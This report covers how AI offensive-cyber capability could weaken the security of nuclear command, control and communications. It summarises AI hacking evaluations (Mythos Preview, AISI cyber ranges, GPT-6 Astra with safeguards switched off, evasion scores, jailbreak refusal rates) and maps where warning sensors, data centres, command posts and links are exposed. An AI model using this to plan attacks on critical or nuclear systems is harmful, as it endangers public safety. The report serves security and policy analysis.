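# Frontier AI Hacking Capabilities and the Security of Nuclear Command, Control and Communications

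## Nuclear deterrence and the systems that carry it out

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation that no attacker could accept. The threat depends on weapons and on the sensors, command posts, networks and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to nuclear forces. These supporting systems and procedures are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Much of NC3 consists of computers and the links between them, and general-purpose AI models have become strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. This raises the question of whether a rival's AI could make a state doubt that it can retaliate.

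In an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that nuclear weapons limit how far a strong state can coerce a weaker one. The American economy is, by his figure, about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage on matters that Russia cares about enough to risk nuclear escalation. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, generally expect that limit to survive advances in AI. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident and thinks a large lead in AI could remove it.

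### Three ways to defeat a second strike

Both positions in that disagreement depend on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When two rivals have it, a first strike by either would be suicidal. The number of warheads matters less than how many would survive, so states keep missiles in hardened silos, on mobile trucks or on submarines.

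Lalwani listed three ways to take away a state's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the weapons nearly at once, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", but it would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and a single submarine that escaped would probably be enough to make the strike fail. It could intercept the missiles after launch, but it would have to hit what may be hundreds of missiles, hidden among decoys, in under thirty minutes. Or it could disable the command system so that surviving weapons never receive an order to fire. This last approach depends most on hacking and is the subject of this report. Winter-Levy considered cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and also the most uncertain.

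In practice an attacker would combine these methods. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, points out that an attack on NC3 can be worthwhile without paralysing the victim. If it only shortens the warning, slows the decision or delays the message, it gives other weapons more time to destroy the missiles on the ground. The whole operation would be a counterforce strike, which targets an enemy's nuclear forces and their command system rather than its cities. But an attacker who gains twenty minutes must still find and destroy the weapons within that time.

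### One warning and one order

The American system is the best documented, and it is easiest to understand by following a single alarm through it. If Russia launched land-based missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rising rockets within minutes. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere would pick up the warheads later, as they coasted through space.

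*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official handbook, describes the four steps the sensor data then goes through: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. Computers combine the reports and compare them with other intelligence. Officers speak with the sensor sites to confirm what the displays show. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, judges whether an attack on North America is in progress. The assessment draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so one faulty instrument should not be enough to raise a credible alarm.

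Two false alarms showed the value of that rule. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) recounts how a training tape in 1979 and a failed computer chip in 1980 each produced false warnings of a Soviet attack and put American nuclear forces on higher alert. Neither incident involved an enemy tampering with the computers. The Pentagon responded with guidance on independent confirmation.

If the warning appears credible, the president joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary and the country's top military commanders, who describe the attack and the options for responding. The president alone makes the decision. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule, which official guidance reaffirmed in 2024, to a 1948 National Security Council policy. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order. A military aide who stays close to the president carries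 a case with prepared war plans, and the president proves his identity with codes from a card.

Missiles launched from Russian territory would take around thirty minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the American coast perhaps half that. According to a Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, some analysts estimate that, once the mechanical steps are accounted for, the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. This estimate assumes the president wants to launch on warning, which means firing back on sensor evidence before the enemy's warheads land. The president could instead wait, because bombers can leave their bases early and submarines at sea would probably survive an attack. Washington deliberately leaves unclear which it would do.

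The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon works with Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, to turn the president's order into an emergency action message, a short, encrypted instruction that crews can authenticate. The message goes out over several paths at once, including ordinary radio, protected satellites and E-6B aircraft that trail long antennas. These antennas transmit at very low frequencies, which pass through seawater, so submarines can receive the message without surfacing and giving away their position.

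The crews who receive the message check it against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm it and act independently. Electronic locks on most American weapons, known as permissive action links, prevent arming without the right code. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but land-based missiles cannot be recalled once launched. If an attack destroys the command centers on the ground, airborne ones take over, and the E-6B aircraft can itself launch the land-based Minuteman III missiles.

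American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces and managing them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, separates the authority to command from the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which a president exercises it. Hacking cannot take away a president's legal authority, but it might cut the president off from the forces or give him a false picture of what is happening.

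### Scale, and a double demand

Estimates of how many systems make up NC3 vary. Lalwani put the number at more than 150. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025) gives about 204. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250, and Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components. The figures probably differ because each author defines a single "system" differently, and outsiders have no public list to check them against. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, adds that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and that even full official descriptions omit many conventional networks that feed into NC3. The parts range from ordinary telephone lines to classified satellite links, and some are commercial.

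Press arrives at a much smaller number by counting targets for a physical attack. He estimates that an attacker who wanted to destroy America's nuclear delivery systems would face roughly 500 targets, but that the country probably has only a few dozen critical command nodes. NC3 therefore presents few targets for missiles, but to hackers it is a large and uneven collection of machines, with many places to get in and many separate channels that would have to fail together. This redundancy protects a launch order as long as the backups do not share a flaw.

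All of these parts must meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. The forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. Engineers and officers also call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control.

The "always" and "never" requirements conflict. Every lock, code and second signature makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but is also one more thing that can fail when a real order comes through a damaged network. Spreading launch authority among more commanders makes a genuine order more likely to get through, but also a wrong one. A cyberattack could stop a genuine order or corrupt the information a leader uses to decide whether to give one. Most of the argument about AI and retaliation concerns the "always"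 requirement, but a remedy that neglects "never" could leave everyone worse off.

### Other countries' arrangements

Other nuclear states have solved the same problem differently. Britain relies only on submarines, and each carries a letter in which the prime minister may have left instructions in case an attack destroys the state. France has submarines and also aircraft that carry nuclear cruise missiles, and its president can order their use. Russia and China put missiles on road-mobile launchers, which the United States never did because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not have accepted it. Russia also has Perimeter, a Cold War system meant to bring about retaliation if an attack kills the leadership.

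How much a state needs from its NC3 also depends on what its nuclear weapons are for. If their only mission is to punish a nuclear attack, Press argues, the system only has to transmit a simple order to strike targets chosen in advance. China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, so its declared policy is close to this case. A state that plans to use a few nuclear weapons to stop a losing conventional war needs much more from its system, including current information about the battlefield, knowledge of which of its own forces survive, and a way to negotiate afterwards. Press puts Russia, Pakistan and North Korea in this group and thinks even modest damage to their command systems could alarm them.

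Evidence from outside the United States is limited. In their report on a workshop comparing national systems, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues counted at least fifteen NC3 systems to study and covered ten. They warned that secrecy limits what outside researchers can claim. Conclusions about the American system may therefore not apply to other countries, especially poorer ones with fewer backups.

### Strategic stability and the routes to nuclear use

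Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or fears that its rival does. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* also includes manageable crises and controlled arms races in its definition. Press's definition is the most useful for NC3. He writes that two rivals are stable when both are confident that they could absorb a disarming strike and still carry out essential nuclear operations, and when each knows that the other recognises this. By that definition, a loss of confidence is enough to undermine stability, even if every missile and cable works.

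Nuclear use could be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. It is deliberate when a leader chooses it as a means to an end, which includes pre-emption, or striking because the enemy seems about to. It is inadvertent when it results from conventional or cyber operations that nobody intended as a nuclear provocation, for example when a strike on ordinary military communications also cuts links to nuclear forces. It is accidental when it results from error or loss of control, such as a false warning, a malfunction or an unauthorized launch.

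These categories would overlap in real cases. A president who responds to a false alarm by launching does so deliberately, but because of an accident. If an intruder caused the alarm while looking for something else, the launch would also be partly inadvertent. Press shows how fear makes all three routes more likely. A state that thinks its arsenal is vulnerable may raise its alert level, which makes an erroneous warning more dangerous. It may also disperse its weapons and let more people launch them, which makes unauthorised use more likely. In a crisis, a rival may see either step as preparation for an attack and strike first.

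Analysts disagree about how much the short timeline adds to this danger. Some want the United States to give up the option of prompt launch, because a president who had launched in response to one of the Cold War's false alarms within thirty minutes would have started a global war. Others reply that the president can always wait and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. That reply is somewhat persuasive in peacetime, but less so in the middle of a war, when an attack is plausible and the networks are already behaving oddly.

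### Models, flaws and exploits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models on huge amounts of text and computer code and sell them for everyday work, including programming. A model that can write and repair code can also look for mistakes in it. Nearly every large program contains flaws, also called vulnerabilities, that let someone make it do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so the program's owner has no patch to install.

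An exploit usually gives an intruder access to only one machine. To cause serious damage, the intruder has to reach other machines, stay hidden and understand what the equipment does. Some systems are air-gapped, meaning no network connects them to the outside, but people still bring in updates and spare parts. Researchers test how far an AI model can get through these stages on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for trying out attack and defence.

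### From a capable model to a nuclear crisis

The argument that AI models able to find software flaws raise the risk of nuclear war has five steps. The first is capability, which covers whether frontier models can break into well-defended and unfamiliar systems and how much human help they need. The second is exposure, or how much of a nuclear command system runs on software that an attacker could reach through a network, a supplier or a careless employee. A model that is excellent at hacking company networks may still find no way into a forty-year-old radio.

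For an attack to work, the attacker would have to gain access and then use it to block or delay an order across many channels, at a moment of its own choosing. It could not rehearse on the real network because, as Winter-Levy noted, a test might look like the start of the attack. It could rehearse on a simulation, but the simulation's accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about a closely guarded system.

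Even if a disarming strike is infeasible, a government may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate because it does not know what its rival has found using AI models and cannot easily prove that its own networks are clean. Cortino and Murphy also warn that a country could mistake AI-enabled intrusions that merely harass parts of the system for an attack on its nuclear capabilities, and could blame the wrong country.

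The last link is a state's reaction, and doubt can do harm here even without an intrusion. Shanahan gives the example of AI that tracks submarines and mobile launchers. A state that no longer trusts them to survive has more reason to strike first. Doubt about the command system could have the same effect, though a state could also respond more mildly by adding backups or replacing old equipment. Horowitz (2026) judges that the more confident nuclear-armed states are in their second strike, the less likely they are to build AI into their forces in ways that speed up escalation. He offers this as a tentative reading of an early period. If he is right, fear of a rival's AI could lead a government to automate more of its own nuclear operations.

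## What frontier models can do against software and networks

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs the commands it writes, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. This loop can continue for hours without human help.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used such an agent to look for software flaws. Researchers put a program and its source code on a computer with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to check. It then reported either no flaw or a flaw with a demonstration. Many copies worked at once on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain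 serious mistakes. Another copy then reviewed the reports and discarded the trivial ones.

Trial and error works well here because wrong guesses do little harm. The team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't access. Standard tools catch these with almost no false alarms, so an agent can fail hundreds of times and still get a reliable signal when it succeeds. But it needs a copy of the program to experiment on, and very few people outside the armed forces could get the software used in a missile command post, whereas anyone can get a web browser.

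Moving through a network is similar work, but the agent has less information. It starts on one machine, finds out which others it can reach, and looks for a flaw, a password or an insecure setting that gives it access to the next. It has to remember what it has learned over many steps and try another approach when something fails. An AI coding assistant has to do much the same to track down a bug in a large program.

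That overlap explains why hacking ability can appear in a product for programmers. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Outsiders cannot check how a company trained its model, but similar gains in models from OpenAI and Chinese developers make the explanation plausible. If it is right, a country with a strong civilian AI industry will acquire much of this capability whether or not its armed forces ask for it.

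### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and at first gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could fix important software before similar models became common. In about a month of testing, Carlini and colleagues used it to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

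Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the oldest flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total better reflects the cost of a search. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and years of automated testing had missed.

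Building an exploit is harder than finding a flaw, but Mythos Preview improved more at building exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. It still rarely took complete control of well-tested software. In a single pass over roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, it caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of ten targets. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

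Most of this evidence came from Anthropic, which sells the model. Fewer than 1% of the flaws had been fully patched when Anthropic published, so it withheld the details of nearly all of them. However, professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

Academic researchers soon provided harder tests, although Anthropic itself ran Mythos Preview on them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview achieved the highest level of control on 21 of them. No other model reached that level on any flaw with the same tools, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary setup. On ExploitGym, a collection of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview built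 working exploits that used the intended flaw in 157 cases, within two hours each. Opus 4.6 did so in 15. ExploitGym's testers told the models where each flaw was and switched off some protections, so its results measure skill at building an exploit, not at finding a way into an unfamiliar system.

In ExploitBench, publicly known exploits for one browser flaw worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. This reliability matters particularly against military targets. Cheng and colleagues point out that an attacker may get only one attempt. A criminal whose exploit fails can usually move on to another victim, but a state trying to block a nuclear launch order could not.

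The Mythos Preview results are most relevant to the parts of a command system that run a commercial operating system or common open-source code. Age and years of inspection evidently do little to protect such software. The results are much less informative about custom-built military equipment. Keeping its source code secret would not fully protect it, because Carlini and colleagues also had the model work on commercial programs without their source code. An attacker would still need a copy of the military program, and perhaps the unusual hardware it runs on.

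### A simulated company and a simulated plant

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. One of its cyber ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about twenty machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The range's designers planted the flaws, and the attack begins when the intruder already has access to the network.

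In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the chain, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while a later news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, says three. A difference of one success means little with only ten attempts per model. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the chain in six of ten attempts.

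That newer version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Industrial control systems operate physical machinery, often with specialised equipment not found on office networks, so Cooling Tower is the closest of AISI's ranges to purpose-built military hardware. The result suggests that unfamiliar equipment alone will not stop a model.

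Both ranges were easier than a real target of the same size because they had no human defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. From the April result, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had gained access to the network. It added that performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, so a better-funded attacker could probably have gone further. Neither range tested gaining that first access, which is the main difficulty in attacking an air-gapped military system.

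### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, as the institute reported on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the defences: separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research section.

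GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all eleven that finished, and an unrelated technical fault cut off the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, although AISI thought more time or different prompting might have helped it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

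The models' methods may matter more than their speed. They formed theories about how the network's services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. If it can reach an unusual military network, a model that can investigate unfamiliar systems is a more serious concern for the network's owners than one that only repeats published techniques, which would be of little use against equipment nobody has written about.

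AISI ran these tests under conditions that favoured the models:

- The institute switched off the cyber safeguards, as the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear.
- No security team watched the network or responded to the intrusion.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials.
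- One Windows feature that protects credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The safeguards matter a great deal for ordinary users. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards matter less for nuclear rivalry, because a government could train its own model or obtain an unrestricted version from a company under its jurisdiction.

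The configuration error is a bigger problem for applying the result to nuclear command. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models in effect started with a foothold in the network, and that AISI's next version will test starting from outside and from inside separately. Until then, Zero Energy is good evidence that a model can take over a carefully configured network from within, but weak evidence that it can get in from outside.

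The range had no cloud services, real users or internet access, so in that respect it may resemble a classified network more than a typical company's. Zorz notes that most organisations now depend on cloud services, so a network kept entirely on its own premises is unusual in business. Armed forces have more reason to build one. But Zero Energy's network was small and ran ordinary Windows systems. Taking control of an administrator's account is also a much narrower task than stopping a message that travels by several independent radio and satellite links.

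Zero Energy also left open whether the models could have stayed hidden. A test of GPT-6 Astra by the security company Irregular gives some reason to doubt that they could. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's average success rate on individual challenges in finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored almost the same on evasion challenges, at 52% and 51%. An intruder in a nuclear command network might have to stay unnoticed for months, so limited skill at evasion is probably the most relevant weakness in the published results.

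Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", which seems to conflict with AISI's report that the same model defeated a hardened network. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened", since AISI's range had no one monitoring it and revealed part of the attack route. The disagreement is still a reason not to assume that success on Zero Energy carries over to the best-defended systems.

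### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates how dangerous a model's abilities are on its own scale, where the top level for hacking is "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

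Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level. In November it said that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol, met the threshold. AISI said its results supported the rating for the two Astra models. Thesis9 clarifies that this support concerns the second definition of Critical, the new attack from a general goal. Zero Energy was a simulation, so it could not show that a model can break into many real critical systems, and none of these tests used a military network. The rating is therefore strong evidence of general hacking skill, but it does not show that a nuclear command system is vulnerable.

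These limits may not be permanent. In April, the best model completed an attack on a weakly defended network with planted flaws three times in ten. By November, two models were reliably completing attacks on a better-defended network without planted flaws. AISI calls its December results "a floor, not a ceiling". A state attacking a nuclear rival would have larger budgets, better supporting software and people to guide the agent, and AISI says any of these could improve the results.

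### How quickly others catch up

The strongest models are American and closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it or monitor its use. In mid-2026 AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and judged that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

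The size of the gap depends on the test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than its short-task scores would suggest, falling below a model that came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. But a full-length run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only about $1.19, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because they come from fewer tests.

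AISI also warned that the lag it measured may not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. If that lag held, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. In May, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months.

When one nuclear rival lags another by a few months, the leading country has only a short time to repair its own systems before others have similar tools. During those months, the lagging country must worry about flaws that its rival's models can find and its own cannot. Downloadable models are an imperfect measure of the lag, because a government or company may hold stronger models that it has never released.

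### More patches, and then more attacks

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally change cyber attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said. China's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns.

Defenders' work changed first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, without a comparable rise in attacks. By early November, the developers of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to figures from the NCSC's chief reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin,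 2026).

Developers can't patch a flaw they don't know about, and a government that found one in a rival's command system would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on November 24 that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because capable open models had become cheap. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency said the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. So far, AI has mostly made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is somewhat reassuring for organisations with good basic security, but it is little evidence of what intelligence agencies can do, because they would not waste a valuable zero-day on an ordinary company. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*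 (2026) advised that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

Experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to eventually gain the advantage, because developers will use models to remove flaws before releasing new code, but they concede that attackers could lead in the meantime. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argues that attackers will benefit more for now because they can use AI more freely than defenders. Chismon's argument seems stronger for nuclear command systems in the next few years. The owners of these systems have the advantage of being able to search code that an attacker may never see, but finding a flaw helps them only if they can repair it without breaking a system that must work at all times.

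## Where nuclear command systems are exposed and how they are defended

The armed services built the American nuclear command system one program at a time, adding radars, satellites, aircraft and radios from the 1950s onwards without designing them as a single network. Cortino and Murphy date the last significant upgrade to the 1980s. The resulting mix of equipment is hard to maintain, but much of it is also hard to hack. In Heeley's podcast episode *Can You Hack a Nuke?*, the nuclear weapons researcher Matt Korda compares breaking into equipment from fifty or sixty years ago to "hacking a typewriter".

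The Pentagon is now replacing much of that equipment with digital systems. Hays sees growing risk where old machines connect to new ones, because malware or false signals can enter there. The connections between the parts would determine how far the damage spreads.

### The shape of the network

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that most writing on hacking and nuclear war has overlooked network structure. She found many contradictions in this literature. For example, some scholars expect doubts about hidden vulnerabilities to push states into striking first, while others expect the same doubts to make them cautious. Schneider thinks network structure may explain when each is right.

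A node is a point in a network that sends, receives or processes information, and a hub is a node with many links to others. A network of many small nodes with several routes between them, such as the internet, can keep working after losing a great many nodes at random, while one that relies on a few large hubs may collapse after losing far fewer. An attacker would aim for the busiest nodes, so a network's tolerance of random losses somewhat overstates how well it would survive an attack. But centralised networks are more efficient and easier to control, and a government does not want many places from which somebody could send a launch order.

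Schneider also asks whether nuclear forces share their network with conventional ones, which specialists call entanglement. Combining the two questions gives four cases:

| | A few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

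The design of a nuclear command network affects how well an attacker can predict the results of an attack. If a rival runs a purely nuclear network through one or two hubs, an attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect serious, lasting damage, so a first strike looks more promising. If conventional forces use the same hubs, an enemy has ordinary military reasons to attack them and may damage nuclear command without intending to. If the network has many small shared nodes, no single attack is likely to be decisive, but the network becomes so complicated that its operators may not foresee how a fault will spread.

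These are hypotheses that Schneider derives from network theory and applies to public descriptions of nuclear forces, without testing them against actual attacks on nuclear command. No real system fits neatly into one box of the table. For example, American sensors have many nodes and routes, but there are few American command posts.

### Warning sensors

Software has interpreted warning data for decades. Missile-warning satellites in the 1970s automatically picked out a rocket's heat from the background, and early radars automatically filtered out clutter. Upgraded radars now do much more of this work digitally.

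Schneider points out that hacking each type of sensor takes a different exploit and a different way in, and that computers comparing many sensors can discard a reading that does not fit. She therefore expects attacks on individual sensors to have little effect on the system as a whole.

That conclusion applies better to the broad collection of spy satellites, aircraft and listening posts than to missile warning. For the first sign of a launch, the United States still depends heavily on six infrared satellites, which John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called "big, fat, juicy targets". If all six shared a software flaw, an attacker might disable one of the two independent sources that officers use to confirm an attack. Radar, the other source, has gaps. Hays notes that the United States closed south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, which reduced its coverage of missiles arriving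 from the south.

Blinding a sensor would take away some of leaders' warning time. Making it give false readings might be worse, as Heeley's account of a Soviet false alarm in 1983 suggests. A satellite registered sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles and because the ground radars showed nothing. To fool a careful officer, a hacker would have to make satellites and radars show the same false attack at the same time.

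### Data-processing centres

All these sensors send their data to far fewer places, which Schneider considers a more serious weakness. Shared centres combine the readings, increasingly with machine learning, and the military is moving more of the work to cloud computing, which concentrates data in large facilities. The network can keep working if it loses many sensors, but it depends on the centres. Many important sites are also close together. Hays names Washington and Colorado Springs as places where a coordinated attack or a natural disaster could affect several at once.

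Schneider considers several ways to attack a centre. A capable state might cut off its power or cooling, but generators and manual backups should restore them fairly soon, so this would help only an attacker who timed a strike to coincide with the brief outage. Breaking in through the centre's cables or its radio and satellite links would often require physical access, which is very difficult to get. She worries most about an intruder who leaves the centre running but changes its data.

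Her reason is that when equipment stops working, operators notice and switch to a backup, but when it keeps working and gives wrong answers, they have no reason to switch. The backup may also be receiving the same bad data. If operators discover a false reading, they may stop trusting everything else the centre produces, including accurate warnings. Complicated algorithms make this worse because operators cannot easily check the results. The danger would be greatest if fear of hacking had already led a government to put its forces on alert or to give subordinates authority to launch.

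There are reasons to doubt that bad data would lead to a launch. Schneider herself notes that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspected hacking. An intruder would also need to know what genuine data look like to fake them convincingly. Still, she is probably right that a centre's owners should worry more about corrupted data than about the centre's destruction, because an attacker could destroy it with a missile but would need access to its systems to mislead its operators through them.

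### Command posts

The main American command posts are in the Pentagon and at Strategic Command's headquarters in Omaha. Hardened alternatives are inside mountains in Pennsylvania and Colorado, and others are on aircraft. All use software to display information, connect leaders and prepare orders. The aircraft can withstand the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, but Hays says that their software, encryption and network defences need constant upgrades.

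These posts form a fragile network because there are few of them, they have few links, and orders travel in one direction. Governments accept this fragility to keep tight control.

Command posts are also very hard to reach. According to Schneider, a hacker would have to tap fibre-optic cables on American soil or intercept encrypted signals from within line of sight. She calls these posts the most difficult targets and the most dangerous vulnerabilities, but concludes elsewhere that attacks on data are the most dangerous. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to the harm a successful attack would do and the second also reflects how likely an attack is to succeed. An attacker who disabled one post would still face the others, and getting through every backup would be far harder.

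### Radio, satellite and cable links

Anyone within range can pick up a radio signal, but encryption stops a listener from reading or changing it. As with jamming, an attacker who interferes with a radio link has to be close enough to reach it and may reveal itself, which makes it hard to attack many links at once.

Satellite links are somewhat easier targets because many of their ground stations stay in one place. The main protected satellites, known as AEHF, can resist jamming and are certified for nuclear use, but they mostly carry conventional military traffic, so an enemy might interfere with them during a conventional war.

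Cables are the most secure of the three because an attacker needs physical access to them, which is difficult to get on an opponent's territory and easier under the sea. But a commander can use a cable only if they can reach one end of it. Cortino and Murphy add that the communications network depends partly on commercial infrastructure and that experts often question how much of it would survive an attack.

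If one link failed, an order would be delayed only until it arrived over another. But if several links used the same encryption device or message software, a flaw in that shared part could disable them all at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Counting radios, satellites and cables separately can therefore overstate the number of independent paths. Outsiders cannot tell how much American links have in common because the designs are secret.

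### Weapons and their suppliers

The oldest nuclear weapons may be the least exposed to hacking. HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reproduces findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, told GAO that current weapons generally contain little information technology at risk because they are old. Weapons due to enter the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. NNSA's judgement was preliminary and concerned its own weapons, but it fits the general pattern that old equipment gives hackers less to attack.

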